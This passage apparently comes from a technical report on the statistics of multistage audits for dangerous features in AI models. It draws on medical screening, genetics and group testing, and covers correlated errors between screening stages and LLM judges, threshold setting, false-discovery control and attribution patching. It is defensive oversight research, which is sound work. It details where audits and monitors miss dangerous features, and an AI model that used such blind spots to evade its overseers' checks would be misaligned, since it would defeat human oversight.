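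The two intermediate rules catch most of what the series rule misses, with 200 to 300 false alarms. However, both run the re-test on nearly everything, which is feasible only if the re-test is also quick. Two quick screens followed by one slow confirmation test meet this condition, and about 20,000 candidates go on to the slow test. Requiring two flags out of three also means that an item can be reported even if the confirmation test rejected it. WHO (2023), the World Health Organization's guidance on HIV testing, advises against a similar arrangement, in which a third test settles a disagreement between the first two, because studies had shown that such tiebreakers make false diagnoses more likely.

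The choice of rule for combining test results matters most when the tests are weak. Böttcher and colleagues analyzed three common COVID-19 antigen tests with sensitivities between 68% and 75%. Flagging anyone who tests positive on at least one test would catch 97.5% of infections and falsely flag 1.3% of healthy people. Flagging only people who test positive on all three would catch just 35% of infections. These results assume that the tests' errors are independent.

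### What rarity changes

Odds show the effect of rarity most clearly. Each stage has a likelihood ratio, its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate, which is how many times more likely it is to flag a dangerous item than a harmless one. If the stages' errors are independent, each positive result multiplies the odds that an item is dangerous by that stage's ratio. In the example, the starting odds are about 1 to 100,000. The screen multiplies them by 90, the re-test by 90 again and confirmation by 95, for a total factor of 769,500. The final odds are 7.7 to 1, which corresponds to the 88% in the table.

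How much a flag multiplies the odds that a feature is dangerous depends on the tests, while the starting odds depend on the model. The same three stages therefore have the same sensitivity but different precision on models with different numbers of dangerous features.

| Dangerous features per million | Precision after the screen | Precision at the end | Sensitivity | Dangerous features missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
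| 1 | 0.009% | 43% | 77% | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.09% | 88% | 77% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.9% | 98.7% | 77% | 23 |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 99.9% | 77% | 230 |

Precision is highest on the models where the audit misses the largest number of dangerous features. An examiner who checks a hundred candidates and finds nearly all of them real learns that dangerous features are common in that model, but not what share of them the screen caught.

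HIV programs adjust the number of stages to the prevalence. WHO warns that two positive tests in a row become considerably less reliable for diagnosis when fewer than 5% of the people tested have HIV, whereas three in a row remain reliable. An auditor would expect dangerous features to be far rarer than that, so a model audit needs either more stages or much lower false-positive rates. But the true prevalence inside a model is unknown, so any precision calculated in advance depends on a guess. It is usually more practical to measure the precision of the final list directly by investigating each entry thoroughly, because the list is short.

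### When stages share their mistakes

All these figures assume that the stages make independent errors, which is rarely realistic. Noumi and colleagues show how quickly the benefit of a second stage can disappear. In their example, which uses illustrative error rates rather than measured ones, a quick scorer and then a judge screen 1,000 attempts to make a model misbehave, 50 of which succeeded. The scorer has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, so it flags 45 successes and 285 failures, a precision of 0.14. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. If its errors are independent of the scorer's, it removes about 256 of the 285 false alarms and precision rises to 0.57.

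They then let the judge behave like the scorer a share $\rho$ of the time and judge independently otherwise. If it copies the scorer on everything the scorer flagged, its effective rates are

$$s_2(\rho) = \rho + (1-\rho)\,s_2, \qquad f_2(\rho) = \rho + (1-\rho)\,f_2.$$

At $\rho = 1$ both rates are 1, so the judge approves everything and adds nothing. Much less copying still lowers precision substantially, to 0.30 at $\rho = 0.25$ and 0.21 at $\rho = 0.5$. Noumi and colleagues describe the judge as copying only the scorer's mistakes, which would be slightly worse. If the judge approved all the false alarms but still rejected 15% of the real successes, precision would fall to 0.12, below what the scorer achieved alone.

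Copying is even more harmful in the search through a million features because the false-positive rates there are low. Suppose the re-test and confirmation each copy the previous verdict a tenth of the time. Their effective false-positive rates rise from 1% to 10.9%, and 119 false alarms remain instead of one. Precision falls from 88% to 6%, while the number of dangerous features found rises only from 7.7 to 7.8.

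That small rise is not an accident of the numbers. Agreement between tests helps or hurts depending on which items they agree about and on the rule for combining them. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of a disease in sheep, gives formulas that make this visible. The study adds a covariance to each product, a number above zero when two tests agree more often than chance would produce. With $c_D$ for dangerous items and $c_H$ for harmless ones, two tests in series have

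$$S = s_1 s_2 + c_D, \qquad F = f_1 f_2 + c_H,$$

and flagging on either positive gives

$$S = 1 - (1-s_1)(1-s_2) - c_D, \qquad F = 1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2) - c_H.$$

| | Tests in series | Flagging on any positive |
|---|---|---|
| Tests miss the same dangerous items | Helps: fewer are lost at later stages | Hurts: the extra test rescues fewer |
| Tests flag the same harmless items | Hurts: later stages remove fewer | Helps: the false alarms overlap |

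Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000), in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*, identify two harmful combinations, which are parallel tests that miss the same cases and serial tests that raise the same false alarms. The later tests in a staged audit therefore need to raise false alarms on different harmless items than the screen does. If an examiner adds a second screen to reduce misses, the two screens need to miss different dangerous items.

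Böttcher and colleagues give the full range of possible results when nothing is known about the dependence between stages. For the three stages in the example, sensitivity must lie between 0.75 and 0.90, so the audit would find between 7.5 and 9 dangerous features on average. It could raise anywhere from zero to 10,000 false alarms. If the figures for the separate stages are right, an examiner can use them to predict the sensitivity of the series fairly well, but can't predict its precision without testing the stages together.

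### How much dependence real tests show

Fanshawe and colleagues checked the independence assumption against data from 1,309 patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first round caught nine of the ten cancers. If the errors were independent, counting a patient as positive when either test was positive should have raised sensitivity from 0.900 to 0.990. It stayed at 0.900 because the second test missed the same patient as the first. With only ten cancers, this is weak evidence about sensitivity, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.596 to 0.982.

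The false alarms in the same data are more informative, because 1,299 of the patients had no cancer. The first test flagged 129 of them and the second flagged 111. If the two results had been independent, about 11 patients would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. A clinic that required two positive results and assumed independence would have had almost six times as many false alarms as it expected. Something about those patients, such as bleeding from another cause, presumably set off the test both times.

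Tests from different makers can also agree more often than they would if their errors were independent. Böttcher and colleagues compared nine rapid antibody tests for COVID-19 in pairs. Among infected people, both tests in a pair were positive 1.42 times as often as independence predicts, on average. Among uninfected people, both were negative 0.99 times as often as independence predicts, but this ratio is a poor measure of shared false alarms. The tests correctly cleared 95 to 100% of uninfected people, and at 95% the ratio couldn't exceed about 1.05 even if both tests made exactly the same false alarms. An auditor who wants to detect shared false alarms has to count how often two tests flag the same harmless item, because tests with few false alarms will both clear most harmless items anyway.

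Dependence between tests also misleads anyone who uses a second test to check the cases the first one cleared. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests agree on infected people more often than independent tests would, the second test's sensitivity is higher than usual among infected people the first test flagged and lower among those it cleared. A second test that catches 90% of planted positives overall may therefore catch far fewer of those the first test missed, and any estimate of the missed share has to account for this.

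Model audits often use language models to grade answers, which adds another source of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models from seven families was equivalent to only about two independent votes. That implies an average error correlation of roughly 0.44 under the usual formula, in which $n$ judges with average error correlation $r$ count as $n/(1+(n-1)r)$ independent ones.

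Retraining a judge with a new random seed doesn't make its errors independent of the original's. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two judges trained the same way from the same base model, with only the seed changed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second judge added about a tenth of an independent vote. Similar judges can also outvote better ones. On one benchmark, the majority was wrong on 319 items, and removing one cluster of similar judges corrected the majority on 150 of them.

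Noumi and colleagues recommend a second stage that comes from another provider, uses a different type of evidence, or applies a fixed rule. Switching providers is the easiest to arrange but probably the weakest option, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that mixing model families didn't reliably diversify the errors. Using a different type of evidence has worked better, as with the antibody test in the Rtt109 drug screen. If the earlier stages of a model screen relied on a language model's opinion of the screened model's answers, the equivalent would be a confirmation stage that measures the screened model's actions, such as whether it deletes a file.

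Even methods that look different can share a weakness. HIV tests from different manufacturers sometimes react to the same harmless antibodies, and WHO (2015) tells programs to check for this before combining tests. The check has to cover the whole combination, because stages can look independent in pairs but not be independent when all three are taken together. Suppose that any two of the three stages in the million-feature example share just the 100 false alarms that chance predicts, so each pair looks independent. All three could still share the same 100, which would leave the final list with 100 false alarms instead of one and a precision of 7%.

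### From features to a verdict on the model

A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know about the model, not about each feature. Vets face the same step when they test animals in order to classify a herd. *Successful Application of the Gamma-Interferon Assay in a Bovine Tuberculosis Eradication Program* counts a herd as infected if at least one animal tests positive. For a model with $k$ dangerous features and $m$ harmless ones, the same reasoning gives

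$$P(\text{at least one dangerous feature found}) = 1-(1-S)^k,$$

$$P(\text{no false alarm}) = (1-F)^m.$$

The cattle study used an average of 76 animals per herd. A test that correctly cleared 99% of healthy animals would clear only 47% of healthy herds of that size, since each animal is another chance of a false alarm. A model with a million features has far more chances, so even with a false-positive rate of one in a million per feature, the three-stage audit would report at least one feature in 63% of harmless models. If any reported feature counted as proof of danger, the audit would wrongly classify most safe models as dangerous.

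*Strategies for screening young stock for antibodies*, a study of a viral disease in cattle, reports that requiring more positive animals before declaring a herd infected produces fewer false verdicts on healthy herds but misses more infected ones. Similarly, requiring three reported features instead of one before flagging an AI model would reduce the share of harmless models wrongly flagged from 63% to 8%. It would still flag nearly every model with ten dangerous features, but only 22% of models with a single dangerous feature. A one-feature rule would flag 92% of those, though some only because of a false alarm.

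Infection usually spreads through a herd, which makes the herd easier to classify. *Serological Patterns of Brucellosis, Leptospirosis and Q Fever in Bos indicus Cattle*, a survey in Cameroon, estimates that testing ten animals per herd would detect 84% of herds in which 15% of the animals had been exposed to brucellosis, and 91% of herds in which 20% had. We have no similar reason to expect a dangerous mechanism to spread through a model. If the mechanism depends on one feature, the model-level sensitivity is at most the audit's 77% sensitivity for that feature.

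An empty report is therefore less reassuring than it seems. If the audit screened 1,000 models, half of them harmless and half with one dangerous feature each, it would return an empty report for about 184 of the harmless models and 42 of the dangerous ones. About 19% of the models with empty reports would be dangerous, compared with 50% of all the models audited.

The right measure also depends on what the company plans to do next. If it will refuse to release any model with a confirmed dangerous feature, the audit needs to find only one of the ten, which it almost always does. If the company will instead remove the features found and then release the model, the audit needs to find all ten. It would miss at least one in 93% of cases, so a single audit is a poor way to certify that a repair was complete.

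These last figures assume that the audit finds or misses each of the ten features independently, which may not be true. If the features belong to one mechanism, or share the traits that make the screen overlook them, the audit will tend to find or miss them together. The average number found stays at 7.7, but in the extreme case, where the audit always finds either all ten or none, the chance of finding all ten rises from 7% to 77%, and the chance of missing all ten rises from less than one in a million to 23%.

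## How to set thresholds and divide a fixed budget

Those calculations took each stage's error rates as given, but an examiner partly chooses them. A screen usually gives every item a score, and the examiner sets the minimum score an item needs to go on to confirmation.

### Where to put the threshold

Suppose the scores of harmless features follow a bell curve with mean 0 and the scores of dangerous features follow one with mean 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so every threshold misclassifies some features. The table shows the results of four thresholds for a model with a million features, ten of them dangerous.

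| Threshold | Harmless features passed on | Dangerous features caught | Confirmations needed | Added confirmations per added catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% | 1,000 | 220 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 10,000 | 3,200 |
| 1.28 | 10% | 96% | 100,000 | 43,000 |
| 0.52 | 30% | 99% | 300,000 | 550,000 |

If the threshold lets through 10% of the harmless features instead of 1%, the screen catches two more of the ten dangerous ones but requires ten times as many confirmations. Each additional catch requires more confirmations than the one before, so the examiner needs a rule for when to stop.

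Let $c$ be the cost of one confirmation, $m$ the cost of missing a dangerous feature, and $s$ the chance that confirmation recognizes a dangerous feature when it gets one. Confirming a feature with score $y$ is worthwhile if

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid y)\; s\, m > c.$$

The threshold therefore belongs at the score where the chance of danger has fallen to $c/(sm)$. With prevalence $\pi$ and bell curves whose means are $d$ apart, the odds that a feature with score $t$ is dangerous are $\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,e^{\,dt - d^2/2}$. Setting these equal to the break-even odds, $c/(sm-c)$, and solving for $t$ gives

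$$t = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{c}{sm-c}\right).$$

In the example, one feature in 100,000 is dangerous. If a miss counts as much as 100,000 confirmations and confirmation never fails, the logarithm is zero and the threshold is 1.5, halfway between the two means. The screen then sends 6.7% of harmless features to confirmation and catches 93% of dangerous ones. If a miss counts as much as only 1,000 confirmations, the threshold rises to 3.04 and the screen catches about half of the dangerous features. If a miss counts as much as a million, the threshold falls to 0.73 and the screen catches 99%.

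Nobody knows $\pi$ or $m$ precisely, and a tenfold error in either one moves the threshold by about 0.77. The rule is probably more useful in reverse. An examiner who can run only 10,000 confirmations has to stop at a score of 2.33, where about one feature in 8,400 is dangerous. Stopping there makes sense only if avoiding one miss is worth fewer than 8,400 confirmations, and a company can at least say whether it agrees.

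The mean of 3 is also an assumption. If the dangerous features in a real model average 1.5, the 1% threshold catches 20% of them instead of 75%, and the 10% threshold catches 59% instead of 96%. Calibrating only on strong planted positives would hide this loss.

### How much to spend on each stage

Geneticists have worked out how best to divide a budget between two stages. Their genome-wide studies test hundreds of thousands of markers, places where people's DNA commonly differs, for a link to a disease. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Thomas, Casey and colleagues, 2009) describes an optimal design for 500,000 markers when reading one marker in one person costs about 17.5 times as much in the second stage as in the first. The laboratory reads every marker in 30% of the participants, then reads only the 1,850 or so most promising markers in the other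 70%.

The first stage costs an average of 0.3 × 500,000 = 150,000 units per participant, and the second costs 0.7 × 1,850 × 17.5, or about 22,700. The first stage therefore accounts for 87% of the cost, even though each of its readings is much cheaper. The whole study costs 40% as much as a one-stage study with the same chance of finding real links. The best way to divide the budget depends mainly on the number of markers and the ratio of the two prices, and very little on how the genes act. An auditor could likewise plan most of the budget split before knowing anything about the mechanisms.

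As first-stage readings became cheaper, many geneticists dropped the second stage and read every marker in every participant. That worked because both stages measured the same thing. An auditor can run a cheaper screen on more prompts, but more readings of activations can't replace an intervention.

### Controlling false alarms over many tests

Confirmation needs its own threshold, which should depend on the number of candidates. Statisticians usually express a result as a p-value, the chance that a harmless item would score at least as high. An examiner could estimate it by steering with many random directions and counting how often their effect is at least as large as the candidate's. If 1% of harmless items have p-values below 0.01, a threshold of 0.01 produces about 100 false alarms among 10,000 harmless candidates.

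The strictest common response is to limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false alarm in the whole set. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance by the number of tests. To keep the chance below 5% over a million features, a feature should be flagged only if its p-value is below 0.00000005. In the bell-curve example, that threshold would catch 1% of the dangerous features. It is also hard to apply with random directions alone, because tens of millions of them would be needed to estimate such a small p-value directly.

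The false discovery rate is a more lenient target. It is the expected share of false alarms among the items reported, so a rate of 10% means that a list is on average at least 90% correct. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method for controlling it in 1995:

1. Choose a rate $q$, and sort the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $k$-th smallest p-value with the limit $kq/n$.
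3. Find the largest $k$ for which the p-value is within its limit.
4. Report the items with the $k$ smallest p-values, including any that were above their own limits.

The table works through ten candidates with $q$ = 10%.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
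| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.074 | 0.06 | No | No |
| 7–10 | 0.21 to 0.84 | 0.07 to 0.10 | No | No |

The method reports five candidates, whereas a Bonferroni correction at 10% would report two. The method's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positively related ones. A more cautious version, valid under any dependence, divides $q$ by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$ and would report only the top candidate here. Features in a model often rise and fall together, so an auditor should check which version applies.

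In a harmless model, every reported feature is a false alarm, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of reporting anything. An audit that holds this rate at 10% would raise an alarm on at most 10% of harmless models. Controlling the false discovery rate or the family-wise error rate does not limit how many dangerous features the audit misses.

### Why a loose screen suits a strict confirmation

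*Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) points out that screening reduces the correction needed later, because fewer items reach the final test, and describes this as the central idea of a method called screen and clean. The bell curves show how large the effect is. Suppose that confirmation separates dangerous features from harmless ones by 6 standard deviations instead of the screen's 3, that its errors are independent of the screen's, and that the examiner wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm.

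| Screen passes on | Caught by the screen | Then confirmed | Found by the whole audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 94% | 71% |
| 10% | 96% | 87% | 83% |
| 30% | 99% | 81% | 81% |
| Everything | 100% | 75% | 75% |

Even an examiner with unlimited money would do better with a loose screen than by confirming every feature, because the correction for a million tests is so severe. But a screen that passes only 1% of features does worse than no screen. A false alarm at the screen leads to only one unnecessary confirmation, so the stricter threshold should come at the end of the audit, where the tests are more accurate and a false alarm could delay a release or lead a developer to remove a harmless part of the model.

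### Why selected candidates look stronger than they are

An item can pass a screen because its true effect is large or because noise raised its score. Among items that passed, the upward errors are overrepresented, so their average score exaggerates their average effect. Geneticists call this the winner's curse. If an item's true effect is $\beta$, its score has a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold is $t$, its average score when it passes is

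$$\beta + \frac{\phi(t-\beta)}{\Phi(\beta-t)},$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area to the left of a point. At the 1% threshold of 2.33, a feature with a true effect of 3 scores 3.4 on average when it passes. One with a true effect of 1 scores 2.8, almost three times too high, and a harmless one scores 2.7. Lowering the threshold to 1.28 reduces the weak feature's average to 2.0. *Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases* likewise finds the bias most prominent when a study has little power and its threshold is extreme.

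In *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, Palmer and Pe'er (2017) measured how much of the replication failure in 100 genetics papers the winner's curse could explain. The papers reported 1,652 separate links between DNA and traits such as height, and tested each link again in new participants. If the original effects had been accurate, about 91% of the links should have held up, but only 48% did. Correcting for the winner's curse lowered the prediction to 54%, and most of the remaining difference came from papers that overstated their sample sizes or drew the new participants from a different ancestry. In the 39 papers without either problem, the corrected prediction was that 458 links would hold up, and 457 did.

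An auditor who copies effect sizes from the screen into a report will exaggerate them in the same way. The exaggeration also leads to misses, because an auditor who expects a large effect may run too few prompts at confirmation to detect the real one. One correction is to invert the formula to find the true effect that would give the observed score. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023) compares several such corrections. *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis* describes an alternative that repeatedly selects on a random sample of the participants and re-estimates the effect on the people left out.

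### Fresh data or all of the data

The most direct remedy is to confirm candidates on data that was not used to choose them. Wasserman and Roeder (2007), in *High-dimensional variable selection*, developed a method called screen and clean for problems with more possible causes than observations. They split the data into three parts. The first part produces candidate lists of different lengths, the second picks the best list, and the third tests each variable on it. Because the final test uses fresh data, it needs a correction only for the number of variables on that list. When they tried to prove a similar guarantee while reusing the second part for the final test, the required threshold was "hopelessly large".

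Splitting leaves less data for each stage. In a simulation with 100 observations and 1,000 possible causes, the three-part split found 17% of the real causes on average. Splitting the data in half, and using the first half for both building and choosing the list, found 57% and kept the chance of any false alarm near the 5% target. *P-values for high-dimensional regression* (2008) shows that the result of a single random split can also depend heavily on which observations land in which part. Repeating the split many times and combining the results reduces that dependence.

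Auditors have less reason than geneticists to economize on data, because they can often write more prompts, while geneticists can't easily recruit more patients. But a new prompt from the same template may repeat the old prompt's peculiarities, so new prompts should differ in topic, length and wording while still eliciting the same behavior.

Discarding the screen's evidence also wastes information. A candidate that barely passed and one that passed by a wide margin start confirmation as equals. *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (2006) recommends combining the scores from both stages of a genome study. The combined test has to account for the selection, so its threshold $t_J$ satisfies

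$$P(z_1 > t_1 \ \text{and}\ z_J > t_J) = \alpha$$

for a harmless item, where $z_1$ is the first score, $z_J$ the combined score, $t_1$ the screening threshold and $\alpha$ the permitted false-positive rate.

Suppose that the two stages use equal amounts of data, that each separates dangerous from harmless features by 3 standard deviations, and that the examiner accepts one false alarm per million harmless features. If the first stage passes 1% of harmless features, judging the candidates on the second score alone finds 18% of dangerous features, while judging them on the combined score finds 30%. The paper found that joint analysis, which uses the combined score, almost always had more power than using the second score alone, even when the effect differed between stages.

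Palmer and Pe'er object that a combined estimate keeps part of the first stage's exaggeration. Thomas and colleagues add that joint analysis is only a more efficient way to discover links, and that independent replication is still needed. These positions are compatible if the auditor uses the combined score to decide which candidates are real and only fresh data to estimate how strong they are. But simple pooling works only when both stages measure the same thing. An activation difference and a steering effect have different units and sources of error, and pooling them would let a flaw in the screen affect the final verdict. Pooling an early steering test with a later, longer one is safer.

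Fresh data also can't bring back a real cause that the screen discarded. In one of Wasserman and Roeder's examples, two strong causes have opposite effects and nearly always occur together. Each looks unrelated to the outcome when tested alone, while two harmless variables that track them look important. In simulations of this kind, the final list contained a false entry in 14 to 49% of runs instead of the intended 5%, because the real causes were missing from the final test and their effects were attributed to the harmless variables.

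### Spending more on what still looks promising

So far each stage has had a fixed number of tests per item. An adaptive method uses the results to set how many tests each item gets.

Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, does this for one candidate at a time. After each reading $x_i$, the examiner updates a running total,

$$\Lambda = \sum_i \ln \frac{f_D(x_i)}{f_H(x_i)},$$

where $f_D$ and $f_H$ are the likelihoods of that reading for a dangerous and a harmless item. For a sensitivity $s$ and a false-positive rate $f$, the examiner flags the item once the total reaches about $\ln(s/f)$ and clears it once the total falls to about $\ln\frac{1-s}{1-f}$. Between these limits, testing continues.

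Suppose that each prompt gives a reading with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average is 0 for harmless features and 0.3 for dangerous ones. A test with a fixed number of prompts needs about 175 of them to reach 95% sensitivity with 1% false positives. Wald's test needs about 65 on average for a harmless feature and 93 for a dangerous one. Since nearly all candidates from a loose screen are harmless, this reduces the number of prompts by almost two thirds. The limits in Wald's test allow for checking after every prompt, whereas doing this with an ordinary test and stopping at the first significant result produces many more false alarms than its stated rate. The examiner should set the assumed effect to the weakest one that would matter, because if a dangerous feature's true average is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the total tends to drift downwards and the test will usually clear it.

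Haupt, Castro and Nowak (2010) apply a similar idea to the whole list in *Distilled Sensing*. They measure every item crudely, drop those with readings below zero, and spend the next part of the budget on the rest. Readings for harmless items average zero, so each step drops about half of them, while most items with a real positive effect remain. The measurements become more precise as long as each step gets more than half of the previous step's budget.

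Haupt and colleagues simulated distilled sensing with 16,384 items, 128 of them real, and six steps. The first and last steps got equal budgets, and each step in between got 75% of the previous step's budget. The first and last steps therefore each took about a quarter of the total, and an item that reached the last step got about 25 times as much measurement there as in the first. The researchers gave those two steps the most because the first matters most for limiting misses and the last for limiting false alarms. Distilled sensing was highly successful at a signal strength where measuring everything equally gave poor results. At a quarter of that strength (in squared units), it still found about 20% of the real items with 5% false discoveries.

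Distilled sensing's advantage over equal measurement grows with the length of the list. The smallest reliably detectable effect grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of items under equal measurement, whereas a fixed effect size is enough for distilled sensing to detect that something is there. *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation* (2012) shows that distilled sensing comes close to the best detection any adaptive method could achieve. These results assume that every measurement has fresh, unbiased noise, so more prompts won't help find a feature that the screen's method always scores too low. Finding a feature that suppresses the measured behavior would require a second run with the signs reversed.

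Successive halving, a method that machine-learning researchers use to choose among training settings, instead keeps a fixed share of items in each round. An auditor with 1,024 candidates could test each on 10 prompts, keep the better half, test those on 20 prompts, and continue doubling. After five rounds, 32 candidates remain and the search has used 51,200 runs, compared with 163,840 for testing every candidate on 160 prompts. This is a good way to find the few strongest candidates, but if 100 of the 1,024 are dangerous, it will drop at least 68 of them. Distilled sensing has no such limit, because the number of items it keeps depends on their readings.

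### Testing many items at once

Another way to save tests is to combine items. Robert Dorfman proposed this in 1943 for finding syphilis among American draftees, according to *Statistical Physics of Group Testing* (2007). A laboratory mixes blood from several people and tests the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool, and after a positive result the laboratory tests each member separately. With pools of $g$ items and a prevalence of $p$, the average number of tests per item is

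$$\frac{1}{g} + 1 - (1-p)^g.$$

The first term is the item's share of the pool test, and the rest is the chance that its pool is positive. *Pooled testing and its applications in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) recommends choosing the pool size that minimizes this sum. At a prevalence of 1%, the best size is 11, which needs 0.091 + 0.105 = 0.196 tests per item. For 1,100 items, that means 100 pool tests and about 115 individual tests for the roughly 10.5 positive pools, or about 215 tests instead of 1,100. *Group Testing* (2019) calculates that pooling stops helping once about 31% of items are positive.

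When dangerous items are rare, the minimum is roughly $2\sqrt{p}$ tests per item, where $p$ is the fraction of items that are dangerous. Finding ten dangerous features among a million would take about 6,300 tests using pools of 316, instead of a million individual tests. With no limit on the number of stages, the theoretical minimum is about 170.

An auditor can pool components by deleting or patching blocks or subsets of them together, as some of the fast methods for locating a behavior do. But Dorfman's method assumes that a pool tests positive exactly when it contains a positive item, which is often false for the parts of a network. If one component raises the behavior score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, a pool with both may show no effect. If two components can each do the same job, deleting both has an effect but deleting either one alone does not, so the pool tests positive and every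 individual test comes back negative. Removing two harmless components together can also cause a large effect.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that two particular components will share a pool, but it doesn't prevent small effects from adding up. If harmless components have real effects that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, their total has a standard deviation of 3.3 in a pool of 11 and about 18 in a pool of 316. A dangerous component that adds 3 would be hard to notice in the first pool and invisible in the second. Deleting 316 components at once may also damage the model so badly that every pool looks positive. Pooling is most promising when nearly all components have no effect on the behavior, and an auditor can check this on a small sample before relying on pooling.

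### When an added stage makes the selection worse

Adding a second test can lead to worse choices even if it is more accurate than the first. Lagziel and Lehrer (2022), in *Dynamic screening*, imagine a government that has enough preventive medicine for 5% of a population. People's risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a simple test measures each person's risk with an error of up to 0.25 either way. The government can treat the 5% who score highest on this test, or it can give the top 10% a second test, with an error of up to 0.20 either way, and treat the half who score highest on that one.

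The one-stage policy selects people with an average risk of 0.925, and the two-stage policy selects people with an average of 0.922. The difference is small, but the government paid for a second test that made the result worse. It had to admit people with lower first scores so that the second test could reject some of the group. It then ranked the whole group by the second score alone. When the government can treat only 3% and retests 6%, the one-stage policy is better by a stronger standard, since the patients it selects are more likely to exceed any given level of risk.

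The effect reverses when the policy accepts most of the population. It also disappears with enough stages, because each stage then needs to reject only the clearly low scores. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that the selection then approaches the one an error-free test would make.

An audit runs this risk when it keeps a small, fixed number of candidates and ranks them at each stage only on the latest score. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's search also kept a fixed number at each stage, but its later stages improved the selection, probably because their screen had a different kind of error. In *Dynamic screening*, the errors are random and limited in size, so a very high first score nearly guarantees a high risk. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's search, a large change in a feature's activation can be a side effect, which steering exposes.

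The problem doesn't arise in the same form if the audit reports every candidate that passes confirmation, because a looser screen doesn't push real candidates off the list. If the list has a fixed length, for example because a team has time to investigate only 20 features, the examiner can rank the finalists on both scores together. With the right weights, this does at least as well on average as using the first score alone, because the examiner could give the second score zero weight.

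## Fast estimates of which components drive a behavior

Pooled and adaptive tests reduce the number of interventions, but each intervention still needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching avoids most of those runs. It uses calculus to estimate, for all components at once, what activation patching would find. An auditor can then patch only the components with the largest estimates.

### Estimating every patch from one gradient

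Suppose a component's activation is $a$ on the prompt that shows the behavior and $a'$ on the reference prompt. Let $f(a)$ be the behavior score as a function of this one activation. Activation patching measures $f(a') - f(a)$ exactly. Close to $a$, a smooth function stays near its tangent line, so the first-order Taylor approximation gives

$$f(a') - f(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot \nabla f(a).$$

The gradient $\nabla f(a)$ is the rate at which the score changes as the activation changes. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the prompt and 0.5 on the reference, and the score rises by 0.8 for each unit of activation, the estimate is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.8 = −1.2. For an attention head, the activation and the gradient are both lists of numbers, and the dot means multiplying the change in activation by the gradient entry by entry and adding the products.

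Everything in the formula can be computed from three runs of the model. A forward pass on each of the two prompts gives both activations of every component, and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives all the gradients. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda compares the computation needed for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes about as much as four forward passes, 30,000 times less than patching each head and position separately.

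The approximation works best when the patch changes the model only slightly. Nanda found it decent for the outputs of single heads and poor for the residual stream, the list of numbers at each position that every layer adds to. This suits screening, because the approximation is most useful for heads and neurons, which are numerous, and there are few enough whole layers to patch directly.

### How the estimate misses important components

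The toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" can show the worst kind of failure. An attention head compares a query at the current position with a key at each position it can read from, and turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1. With only two positions, the weight on the first word is a sigmoid, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, where $a$ measures how much better the query matches the first word's key than the second word's.

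Suppose the score of "Prize" is $2 + 7\sigma(a)$, where $\sigma(a)$ is the attention weight and $a$ is 6 with the key from "Nobel" and −6 with the key from "World". Patching the key cuts the attention weight from 99.8% to 0.2%, and the score falls by 6.97. But the sigmoid's slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the change is 7 × 0.0025 × (−12), or about −0.21. Because this is only about 1/34 of the true effect, a screen could easily discard the key that the behavior depends on.

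Kramár and colleagues call this saturation and found many such misses among the keys and queries of Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They fix it by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched key or query and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the toy model, the weight changes by −0.995 and the score changes by 7 per unit of weight, which gives the correct change of −6.97. Doing this for every key and query takes less computation than two forward passes.

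The estimate can also be too large. If $a$ started at 0, where the sigmoid is steepest, the estimate for a drop to −6 would be −10.5, while the true effect would be −3.5. Overestimates matter less, because patching the component reveals the error.

Cancellation is the other main cause of misses. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +5.0 and the indirect effect is −4.5, so patching would give a total effect of +0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is +0.05, a tenth of the true value.

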